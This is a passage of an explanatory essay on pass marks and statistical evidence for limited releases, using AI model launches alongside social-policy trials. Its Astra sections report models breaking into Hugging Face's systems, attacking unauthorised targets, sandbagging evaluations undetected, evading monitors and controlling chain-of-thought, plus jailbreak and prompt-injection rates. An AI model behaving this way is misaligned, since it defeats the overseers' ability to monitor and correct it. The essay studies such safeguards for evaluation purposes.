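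The bond was meant to cover a third group. But the government had decided to reform probation and extend supervision to short-sentence prisoners nationwide, which would have removed the untreated comparison group. In April 2014, four months before the first group's results, it announced that the bond would end early. The pass marks that determined who got paid had no influence on national policy.

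A programme at New York's Rikers Island jail did end because it missed its pass mark. From 2012, it gave teenagers held there therapy meant to improve their decision-making. Goldman Sachs agreed to lend up to $9.6 million for it, and the city would repay the full loan if the time participants later spent in jail fell by 10%. Nearly all the eligible teenagers were offered the therapy, so the Vera Institute of Justice, which evaluated the programme, compared them with teenagers jailed in earlier years. It used 19-year-olds, who were not eligible, to adjust for other changes over time.

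In 2015 the institute found no reduction, and the programme closed that August. The city paid nothing, and Goldman Sachs, which had lent $7.2 million by then, lost only $1.2 million because Bloomberg Philanthropies had guaranteed the rest. The result does not prove that the therapy never works, since lockdowns and transfers at Rikers often disrupted the sessions. But the therapy clearly had not worked well enough there to be worth paying for, which was what the city had wanted to find out.

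The decision at Rikers was easy partly because the result was far from the target. Peterborough is the better test of a contract's wording, because its result of 8.4% missed one of the contract's thresholds but would have met the other.

### OpenAI's release of Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful test case for AI pass marks because the company already had a policy that called for them. That policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas in which a model could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability in either of the first two needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model with "Critical" capability in any of the three also needs safeguards during development.

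In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

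In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its framework required the company to stop developing such a model until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The company was already dealing with the aftermath of an incident in which other OpenAI models, during a hacking test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in some training and said that the largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported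 that the company was rewriting the framework.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it released the model broadly, with restrictions on hacking. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and a wider group of vetted defenders was to follow through the Daybreak Blue programme.

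OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed cyber requests refused in a jailbreak test | 59% | 91.5% |
| Runs with an attack on a "honeypot" | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Harmless biology requests not wrongly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
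| Control over its own reasoning on instruction | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first gap probably exaggerates the improvement. Attacker models wrote the test prompts to break earlier OpenAI models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks. This was sensible, but it does not make the test equally hard for both models.

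In the honeypot test, OpenAI gave each model very difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target that the model was not authorised to attack. *Path to Astra* gave the predecessor's rate as 56%. Astra's rate of zero is impressive, but the test covered only one kind of temptation. In a different simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so the institute could not tell how it would behave in a real one.

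The coding figures come close to meeting the criterion for the developer with 200 organisations, which is at most half the current rate. Astra received 34 serious flags for misbehaviour and its predecessor received 73, a ratio of 0.47. The approximate formula used earlier gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.70. Astra was clearly better, but it would not have met that developer's evidence standard, because the true ratio could easily be above one half. OpenAI had not promised to meet such a standard and treated the simulation mainly as a guide to risks inside the company.

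A non-inferiority test is the right kind for the biology figures. OpenAI described the fall from 98.9% to 97.8% as a slight regression, and it would have been within a margin of 2 percentage points if OpenAI had set one. But SecureBio, a non-profit group that tested Astra's biological safeguards, found that the model allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, against 99% for its predecessor. That fall of 3.7 points would have been outside the margin. Someone would then have had to weigh it against a clear gain in the share of requests Astra refused among those SecureBio wanted refused, which rose from 66.2% to 82.9%.

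The last row of the table is the most worrying. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, for signs of misbehaviour. A model that can control this text may be able to hide those signs. When told to follow rules such as avoiding certain words in its reasoning, Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor did in passages of similar length. OpenAI said that it would not accept further losses in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that they were well behaved, but it did not specify the limit.

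### The missing pass mark

OpenAI sets thresholds in advance when it tests for dangerous capabilities. In a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, for instance, the threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56%. For newer biology tests that have no obvious human benchmark, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and chose provisional thresholds.

The system card gives no comparable pass mark for the safeguards. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests, but not whether a rate of 85% would have delayed the release. Yet under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company was supposed to identify "an efficacy threshold" for each safeguard and a way to measure it.

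These thresholds may exist. The card's account of the safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report, and OpenAI left out details that could help attackers. But a pass mark for refusals would reveal little about how to get past them, so the risk of helping attackers is not a very convincing reason to omit it.

Setting a pass mark for safeguards calls for caution because attackers keep changing their methods, whereas capability tests usually have fixed questions and correct answers. A company that promised a score of 90% on one set of prompts could train its model to reach that score while leaving it weak everywhere else. The pass mark should therefore be based partly on attacks that the training team has never seen.

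### When attackers can try again

A refusal rate also gives a misleading impression of safety if attackers can repeat their attempts. At 91.5%, the model fails on 8.5% of the requests in the jailbreak test. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-0.915^{10}\approx 59\%.$$

On these assumptions, an attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer from Astra would be 93% after 30 attempts, while for its predecessor it would be over 99% after ten. An attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get a harmful answer from Astra, compared with between two and three before. That is a real improvement, but it would hardly stop a determined attacker who used a script to automate the attempts.

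Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it, which makes the risk higher than the formula predicts. But the 8.5% may come from a few unusual techniques that most people would never discover. A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing repeated attempts directly. OpenAI did this in a separate jailbreak test, which the model passed only if it resisted every attempt in a series.

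Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, did something similar for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also failed on 8.5% of single requests in the cyber jailbreak test, but the prompt injection result is much better because it allows for repeated attempts.

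Refusals are also only one layer of protection. OpenAI ran the jailbreak test without the public product's other safeguards, which include classifiers that can block an answer and monitoring that can restrict or ban an account. If a classifier independently stopped 19 of every 20 harmful answers that got past the model's refusals, the chance of success per attempt would fall from 8.5% to about 0.4%. The chance of at least one success would then be about 4% in ten attempts and 57% in 200, so how quickly the company banned the account would matter a great deal.

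Layers can fail together, for example when an unusually phrased request confuses both the model and the classifier. Attacking the complete system is therefore the better test. Four private companies did this before Astra's launch and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks in its own searches that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them. A suitable pass mark might be that no outside team obtains a working exploit within a stated number of hours and accounts.

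### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

OpenAI required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what this meant in practice. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the phrase conveys very little, because sufficiently minimising a risk would be the right goal at any level of danger. Its main complaint was that OpenAI never stated how much assurance it needed. The framework lists several arguments that could show a model is safe, such as that it resists jailbreaks or that monitors would catch misuse, but does not specify how strong the evidence for them must be.

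Two committees could follow OpenAI's framework faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about Astra. One number could hardly cover every model and every kind of attack, though, and the framework does give the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, a definite procedure, which is better than none. The group reviews the model's abilities, the tested safeguards and the remaining risk, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection.

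The stakes formula shows what a more definite answer might look like. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a wrong release would cause 198 billion dollars of damage, and an unnecessary month's delay would cost 2 billion. The ratio is again 99 to 1, so OpenAI would need to be 99% sure. Many people would think even a 1% chance of such a disaster far too great a risk to take to avoid a month's delay. They may put a higher value on lives, or think that catastrophes deserve extra weight beyond their average harm. Either view would lead to a stricter pass mark, and OpenAI would have to choose a pass mark before it could say what "sufficiently" meant.

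The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks them to be more specific. For each serious risk, a signatory is expected to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, it can define other criteria. It must explain how it uses the tiers or criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that become less effective. If the risk is not acceptable, the company should not release the model.

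These acceptance criteria cover much of what is missing from "sufficiently minimize". But the Code lets each company choose its own tiers and level of acceptable risk, so a company could set lenient ones. Tiers based on capability also resemble capability thresholds more than pass marks for safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Code and a California law, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

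*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a useful way to connect capabilities with safeguards. A company sets a threshold for a measure of risk and pairs it with a threshold for a measure of control. If a model reaches the first, its safeguards must reach the second, or the company pauses. For Astra, OpenAI published numbers for some measures of risk but not for the matching controls. This was not unusual. All 12 companies in that assessment scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The assessment covered published policies, so some companies may have had stricter internal rules.

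### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the public release of its latest model by six weeks to give researchers more time to improve the safeguards. Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company had also limited its own employees' use of the model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with the researchers' progress by January.

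The delay is good evidence that a poor test result can stop a release at a major AI company even when stopping is expensive. Anthropic also had other reasons to announce it, since Amodei wanted legislation that would make companies hold back models without adequate safeguards and hoped that Anthropic's example would encourage its competitors. Those motives don't show that Anthropic was wrong about its own classifiers.

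Anthropic was also right to hold a stronger model to a stricter standard. If it had compared the new classifiers only with the previous ones, an improvement might have seemed sufficient even though the underlying model had become more dangerous.

Still, as Johnson reports it, the announcement named an outcome (the performance of the classifiers) and a rough date for reviewing it, but not the level the classifiers had to reach. If Anthropic releases the model in January, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the classifiers have improved enough or the company has decided to accept less. They had the same difficulty in June, when Anthropic called the safeguards on Fable 5 "robust enough".

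Anthropic could fix this without revealing how the classifiers work. For the delayed model, it could require that outside testers find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, compared with just over 1,000 for Fable 5. It could also set a maximum share of harmless requests that the classifiers may block. It would need to publish both numbers before the January tests.

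## How much evidence a limited stage can give

A developer can choose a good pass mark and still make the wrong decision because of chance. If the developer with 200 organisations widens access to a model that does not truly meet its pass mark, it has made a *false pass*. If it holds back a model that truly meets the mark, it has made a *false hold*. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors, and call the probability of avoiding a false hold the *power* of a test.

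Customers can lose files because of a false pass, and people who never used the model can be hurt, such as the patients of a hospital that attackers shut down with the model's help. A false hold costs the developer revenue and delays customers' access to the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, defenders also have to wait for it. Since the developer bears most of the loss from a false hold but a smaller share of the harm from a false pass, it will probably guard against false holds more carefully than the public would like.

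The evidence standard in the example protects well against false passes but poorly against false holds. If the new model's true rate of unpermitted actions were exactly half the current model's, it would have only about a 2.5% chance of passing. But suppose the new model truly takes 15 unpermitted actions in 10,000 tasks and the current one takes 40, so the new model should pass. With 10,000 tasks on each model, it would have about a one in seven chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 87,000 tasks on each model, or roughly eight a day at each of the 200 organisations. That is realistic, but the developer has to calculate the number of tasks before the stage begins.

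### Telling two rates apart

The number of cases a developer needs depends mainly on the smallest difference it wants to detect. To compare two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, it needs approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Suppose the current model leaves 10% of tasks unfinished and the new one 8%. The formula gives about 3,200 tasks for each model. With only 500 each, the developer would detect the improvement about one time in five.

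| True rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | 13,500 |
| 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

Halving the difference between two models' event rates roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. Rare events require many cases even when one model causes them twice as often as the other, because most cases contain no event.

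### When nothing goes wrong

The developer hopes to see none of the worst harms during a limited stage, but even if none occur, the true rate could be surprisingly high.

If a harmful event has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The largest *p* that would produce a clean record 5% of the time is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300,000 clean conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the model, a rate at that limit would mean 1,000 harmful events a day.

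Ruling out more than one event a day at that scale would take 300 million clean conversations, or nearly 27,000 a day from each of the 200 organisations for eight weeks. A developer that wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 in the formula with 4.6.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. Drug regulators use it for side effects that nobody observed during a drug's development. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. It would be unfair to tell the public to expect 1,000 harmful events a day, but the developer can't yet promise fewer.

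*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events: how thoroughly people looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The earlier detector for unpermitted actions caught about 15 of every 35. If a detector for a more serious harm caught the same share, no alerts in 300,000 conversations would only show that the rate was below about 1 in 43,000, which at the same scale could still mean up to about 2,300 events a day.

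The number of trials matters just as much when a developer reports a percentage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in one test. Zero cases in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate as high as 3%. With 1,000 runs, that limit falls to 0.3%.

### Looking at the results early

Few developers would wait eight weeks to look at their data, and they shouldn't, because the model might be deleting files in the second week. But if a team checks repeatedly and widens access as soon as the result looks good, each extra check makes a false pass more likely.

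In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, the medical statistician Stuart Pocock (1978) calculated how much repeated checks raise the risk of a false positive in cancer trials. If two treatments are equally good, five evenly spaced checks of the accumulating data raise the chance of finding a significant difference from 5% to 14%, and ten checks raise it to 19%. A developer that checked every week for eight weeks would face a risk between those two figures. Pocock had also surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed results while the trial was running. Most of those who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

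The remedy is to decide in advance how many looks there will be and to require stronger evidence at each. With five looks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below 0.0158 each time, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. He applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 53% of patients on one combination and 34% on the other. This difference would have been significant in a single planned test, but it did not meet the stricter threshold, and Pocock described the advantage as interesting but inconclusive.

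Other methods save most of the permitted error for the end. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, compare three sets of limits for five looks:

| Method | p-value required at the first four looks | At the last look |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Peto | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | Extremely low at first, then rising | About 0.04 |

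The last two suit an AI release better, because early data are scarce and erratic. Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect. Two fifths of the way through, with 143 people in each group, a gap of 16 successes was statistically significant. By the end the gap was still 16, but the groups were much larger, so it was no longer significant.

Planning an early look at the data increases the maximum sample only slightly and can save a great deal of time. In a simulation of online tests, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that adding one early look with O'Brien–Fleming limits raised the maximum sample from 500 people per group to between 502 and 519. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that planned to follow 690 patients. At the first look, after 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004, below the planned limit of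 0.0125, and the investigators stopped recruiting.

Other methods let people check the results whenever they like. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) sets out p-values that remain valid under continuous monitoring. But in *Let Them Peek* (2026), Perini, Garrard and colleagues at Meta argue that such methods are too cautious for a test with a fixed end date, because they reserve part of the permitted error for checks that will never happen. Using about 2,000 of Meta's online experiments, they showed that planned checks could cut the average length of an experiment from 14 days to about eight.

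The developer doesn't need a stricter standard for interim checks that can only lead it to restrict access. Checking for disasters every day and stopping when one appears cannot make a false pass more likely, though it will cause some false holds. But the developer does have to follow its own stopping rule, because Perini and colleagues calculated their limits for success on the assumption that failing experiments stop. If a team continues after a failure, it gets extra chances to succeed by luck, and the calculated error rate no longer holds. Perini and colleagues also warn that an experiment stopped early because of a good result tends to exaggerate the benefit, since luck contributed to that result.

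### When 300,000 conversations count for fewer

All these sums assume that each conversation gives separate information, like another toss of a coin. In a limited stage, many conversations come from the same people doing the same kind of work. Perini and colleagues had this problem with users who returned every day, and corrected for it by calculating an effective sample size. In the simplest case, where every pair of observations has the same correlation $\rho$, *n* observations are worth

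$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the results for the same users on any two days have a correlation of 0.5, 14 days of data are worth less than two days from fresh users.

Suppose each of the 200 organisations holds 1,500 conversations, and any two conversations within an organisation have a correlation of just 0.01. Under the formula, the 300,000 conversations are worth only about 19,000 independent ones. If no harm occurred, the developer could conclude that the rate of harm was below roughly 1 in 6,000, which would allow up to 16,000 events a day in public use instead of 1,000. Holding more conversations at the same organisations would barely help, because each organisation can contribute the equivalent of at most 100 independent conversations, so the developer would have to recruit more organisations. The developer can't measure the correlation of an event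 that never happened, but it could estimate it from more common faults.

Ordinary users come across a weakness by accident, so its frequency in the logs is a fair guide to how often other ordinary users will meet it. It is a poor guide to how often attackers will exploit the weakness, because they search for it deliberately. A prompt that defeats the safeguards might come up by chance once in a billion conversations, but after someone posts it online, it will come up as often as people want to use it.

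*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework that treats ordinary error and deliberate abuse separately. The framework credits a safeguard only with the lower confidence bound on its performance against planted test attempts. If a developer plants 59 harmful requests and its monitors catch all 59, the developer can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of such requests. This test gives little evidence about requests that nobody on the developer's team would think of, so the developer also needs outsiders to attack the system.

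The last problem is that every copy of a model has the same flaws. Two hundred organisations using one model are in effect testing a single assistant, whereas two hundred human assistants would make different mistakes, and a bad one would affect only a few customers. If the model can't handle a new version of some common software, it will fail everywhere at once. Suppose a model's harm rate averages 1 in 100,000 conversations over a year, but all the failures happen on one day. At 100 million conversations a day, that day would bring 365,000 failures. If it were equally likely to be any day of the year, an eight-week stage would have only a 15% chance of including it.

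### Behaviour under test

More data also won't correct an error that affects every test in the same way. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a million test runs will give a very precise estimate of how it behaves when tested rather than how it behaves in deployment.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Transformer quoted OpenAI's system card as saying that if the model did this, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. In most of these tests, OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid detection, so the results show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. Other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to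 break safety rules. But the ability alone weakens the evidence, because a good result could come from a good model or from one that is hiding something.

A limited stage has an advantage over laboratory tests because the customers and their tasks are real. The developer can compare the model's behaviour in laboratory tests with its behaviour in the logs from the limited stage. If unpermitted actions are three times as common in real work as in similar test tasks, the developer should trust the logs. Agreement between the two is reassuring, but a model that could tell it was still being closely observed might behave well in both.

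### A trial that could not settle the question

Even a careful experiment may not show whether a model is safe or dangerous. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused to make biological weapons. AI companies had long worried about this, but most of the evidence came from written tests. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

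The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus, and staff who did not know which group a sample came from assessed the results. The preregistered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. After the trial, but before learning who had used AI, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus.

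Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). AI could therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the top of the interval corresponds to about 17% with it.

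The researchers had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people in each group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. The work was much harder than the experts they consulted had expected. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group by the formula above, more than four times as many as they had.

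Some other results suggested that AI did help. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, this difference was significant. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they devised after seeing the data, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

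Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. That fairly describes what happened in the laboratory, but it goes too far as a claim about the true effect, because the trial could not rule out a doubling, which most people would call substantial. There was also no agreed figure for how much help would be dangerous, so people might still have disagreed about how to interpret the results of a larger trial with a narrower interval.

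Anthropic had been in much the same position, which Karnofsky described as a "grey zone" where it could not show that a risk was either low or high. Looking back on the first responsible scaling policies, he thought he had overestimated how much tests of dangerous abilities would reveal about actual risk. He had also expected policymakers to be more willing to treat AI as dangerous until somebody proved it safe.

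### Who has to prove what

A finding of "no significant difference" can be consistent with a large difference, as it was in the laboratory trial. The conclusion to draw from such a result depends on who has the burden of proof, so a success criterion has to assign that burden beforehand.

Two release criteria can both sound responsible and still lead to opposite decisions on the same data. Suppose the new model deletes files it should have kept in 6 of 10,000 tasks, and the current model does so in 4 of 10,000. The ratio is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 5.3. A developer who has committed to release unless the new model is significantly worse would release it, because the interval includes 1. A developer who has committed to release only if the data rule out a doubling of the deletion rate would wait, because the interval extends above 2.

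If those who suspect harm have to prove it, the developer can pass more easily by collecting less data. With 1,000 tasks, only a very large increase in file deletions would be statistically significant. If the developer instead has to show that the model is good enough, it has a reason to recruit more organisations and keep better logs, which only the developer can do. If both models delete files in 4 of every 10,000 tasks, the developer would need about 82,000 tasks on each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate.

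For very rare disasters, no practical number of tasks would be enough to establish the risk by direct count. A rule requiring such a count would block every release, including models that would do a great deal of good. The developer therefore has to meet its burden of proof with other evidence, such as the results of outside attacks on the safeguards, and the criterion should specify that evidence and how good it must be.

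The burden of proof should also depend on what happens when nobody can meet it. Karnofsky did not object to Anthropic strengthening its protections without proof of danger, but he objected to it having to pause under similar uncertainty while its competitors carried on. He feared that people would see such a pause as crying wolf. Critics can reasonably reply that weak evidence of danger is not very reassuring when the possible harm is a pandemic. But the developer in the example can accept the burden of proof because it would only have to keep access limited for a few more weeks.

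Srivastava's framework allows for this with a third result, "insufficient", alongside pass and fail. Missing evidence never counts as a pass, and an insufficient result extends the pilot. A developer could abuse this by extending the stage until it had a lucky week, so an extension has to count as another planned analysis. With two evenly spaced analyses, Pocock's limit is a p-value of 0.0294 at each. A developer that wants the option of a second eight weeks should therefore use the 97% confidence interval instead of the 95% one on both dates, and pass the stage only if the whole interval lies below one half.

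## What a small, early stage can say about a wide, later one

Suppose the new model passes because, after eight weeks with the 200 organisations, the whole confidence interval lies below one half. The developer now has good evidence about those customers, at that level of use, over that period. General release will add other customers, in far greater numbers and for much longer. A sound result may not hold after general release for three reasons, each of which has its own test.

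People who join later may use the model differently from those who had it first. To test for this, the developer can group early users by traits such as experience and compare the groups' results. If the results differ, the overall figure will probably change when the mix of users does.

The model's effect on one user may depend on how many others have it, so results from a small stage may not hold at a larger scale. Evaluators can test for this by identifying what each user needs that is in short supply and, where possible, comparing places where few people have access to the model with places where nearly everyone does.

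An early stage may end before an effect grows, fades or first appears. The developer can look for a trend during the stage and keep measuring the first participants afterwards.

Collecting more data of the same kind solves none of these problems. A longer stage with the same 200 organisations would still include no attackers, and doubling the number of organisations would not reveal what happens after a year.

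### Moving to Opportunity

Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development enrolled 4,604 families in an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. The families had children and lived in public housing in very poor parts of five cities. The department randomly assigned them to three groups. It offered one group counselling and a rent voucher that, for the first year, they could use only in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate below 10%. It offered another group an ordinary voucher and made no offer to the control group.

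Families who moved became healthier and safer, but the adults did not earn more. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, estimated that using the restricted voucher lowered adults' earnings by 4.7%, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper end was a 12% gain. The effect did not grow as the adults spent more years in better neighbourhoods, so waiting longer would not have produced a gain.

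The children's results were different. Chetty and his colleagues used tax records up to 2012, when many of the younger children were in their twenties. Children who were under 13 when their families entered the experiment, and whose families used the restricted voucher, had incomes in their mid-twenties $3,477 a year higher, or 31% above the control group's average. Those who were 13 to 18 at entry gained nothing and may have lost a little, perhaps because the move disrupted their friendships and schooling.

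Chetty and colleagues found no effect on the children's economic outcomes when they used only the data up to 2008 and did not separate the children by age. An evaluator who had run the same analysis ten years after the last families enrolled would have missed a large benefit.

The researchers went back to the experiment with a specific prediction, taken from a separate study of more than five million families, that younger children would gain more. That makes their result less likely to be the kind of false success that splitting children by age so long afterwards can produce. The result also survived a correction for the many subgroups that researchers had examined over the years. The reason the younger children gained more is much less clear. They had more years in a better neighbourhood, but moving may also have disrupted their lives less.

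A measurement date fixed in advance therefore has to allow enough time for the outcome to occur. Researchers could measure adults' earnings within a few years, but they would have to wait for an eight-year-old to grow up before measuring that child's adult earnings.

### Was age four too early?

"It needs more time" is also a convenient reply to a disappointing result. In 2018 and 2019, Baby's First Years recruited 1,000 low-income mothers in four US metropolitan areas shortly after they gave birth. It randomly assigned 400 of them to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20 a month, to spend as they liked.

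*The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reported results at age four, when mothers in the higher-payment group had received about $16,000. The researchers had preregistered four primary outcomes: language, executive function (skills such as controlling attention and switching between rules), social and emotional problems, and a measure of brain activity. They found no significant difference between the groups on any of these or on three secondary outcomes. They had predicted the direction of six of the seven effects, but only two of those six estimates were in the predicted direction.

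Critics of cash payments treated this result as an answer. AEI's *Free Cash to Poor Families Isn’t Helping the Kids* did so in its title, and the Heritage Foundation's *Universal Basic Income Has Failed Before, but Can It Help Impoverished Children?* stressed that there was no evidence of a difference on any of the seven measures. CLASP (2025), an anti-poverty organisation, warned against drawing such a broad conclusion while the research was still going on.

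Noble and colleagues considered several explanations. Four years of payments might be too short, or the benefits might appear only when the children are older. The payments might have been too small, since they came to 18% of the average mother's income at the start and inflation then reduced their value. Pandemic aid could have made the payments matter less, because in 2021 alone the mothers were eligible for about $15,000 in government aid. Or extra income alone might not affect early development.

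The critics are right that the age-four prediction failed. The researchers had chosen their sample to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations at that age, because earlier studies had led them to expect at least that much. They had originally planned to assess the children at three, but the pandemic forced a delay, so it is hard to argue that four was too early.

The result does not rule out smaller effects, or benefits that appear later, as they did in Moving to Opportunity. But expecting a later benefit is a new prediction, and it needs its own date and pass mark. The researchers planned another assessment after six years of payments, which would give both sides a chance to commit to their predictions beforehand. Early positive results can also mislead. After one year, the team found preliminary signs of a difference in the babies' brain activity, but the preregistered measure showed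 none at age four.

If an AI developer's customers save no time in the first eight weeks, its sales staff may say that people need six months to learn how to use the model, and they may be right. The developer should ask them how long learning will take before the stage begins and, if it finds their reasons convincing, write down six months as the date for judging time saved.

### Class sizes in Tennessee and California

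In the late 1980s, researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to smaller or larger classes, and those in the smaller classes learned more. Chingos (2012) recounts in *Class Size and Student Outcomes* that the result helped make class-size laws popular in other states. In 1996 California began cutting kindergarten through third-grade classes from about 30 pupils to 20, at a cost of more than a billion dollars a year.

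The Tennessee experiment compared classes of different sizes while holding the quality of teachers roughly constant. California could not do this because its reform created 25,000 teaching posts in two years. Tes, a British education magazine, reported an estimate that the plan would need 20,000 new teachers when the state certified only about 5,000 a year. According to Education Week (2004), more than a fifth of the teachers hired in the first year had only emergency credentials. Some schools also turned libraries and computer rooms into classrooms.

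Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, tried to separate the two effects. They estimated that ten fewer pupils per class raised a school's average score by 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.06 in reading, but that a first-year teacher, compared with one who had at least two years' experience, lowered it by 0.10 and 0.07. A class that lost ten pupils but also had its experienced teacher replaced by a first-year one would therefore score about the same as before.

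Most classes did not lose an experienced teacher, so the reform still helped on average. If the share of first-year teachers in a school rose by 20 percentage points, its mathematics score would fall by about 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the gain from smaller classes. The losses were larger in poor areas, partly because experienced teachers left for new posts in richer ones. Within a few years, the share of inexperienced teachers returned almost to its earlier level.

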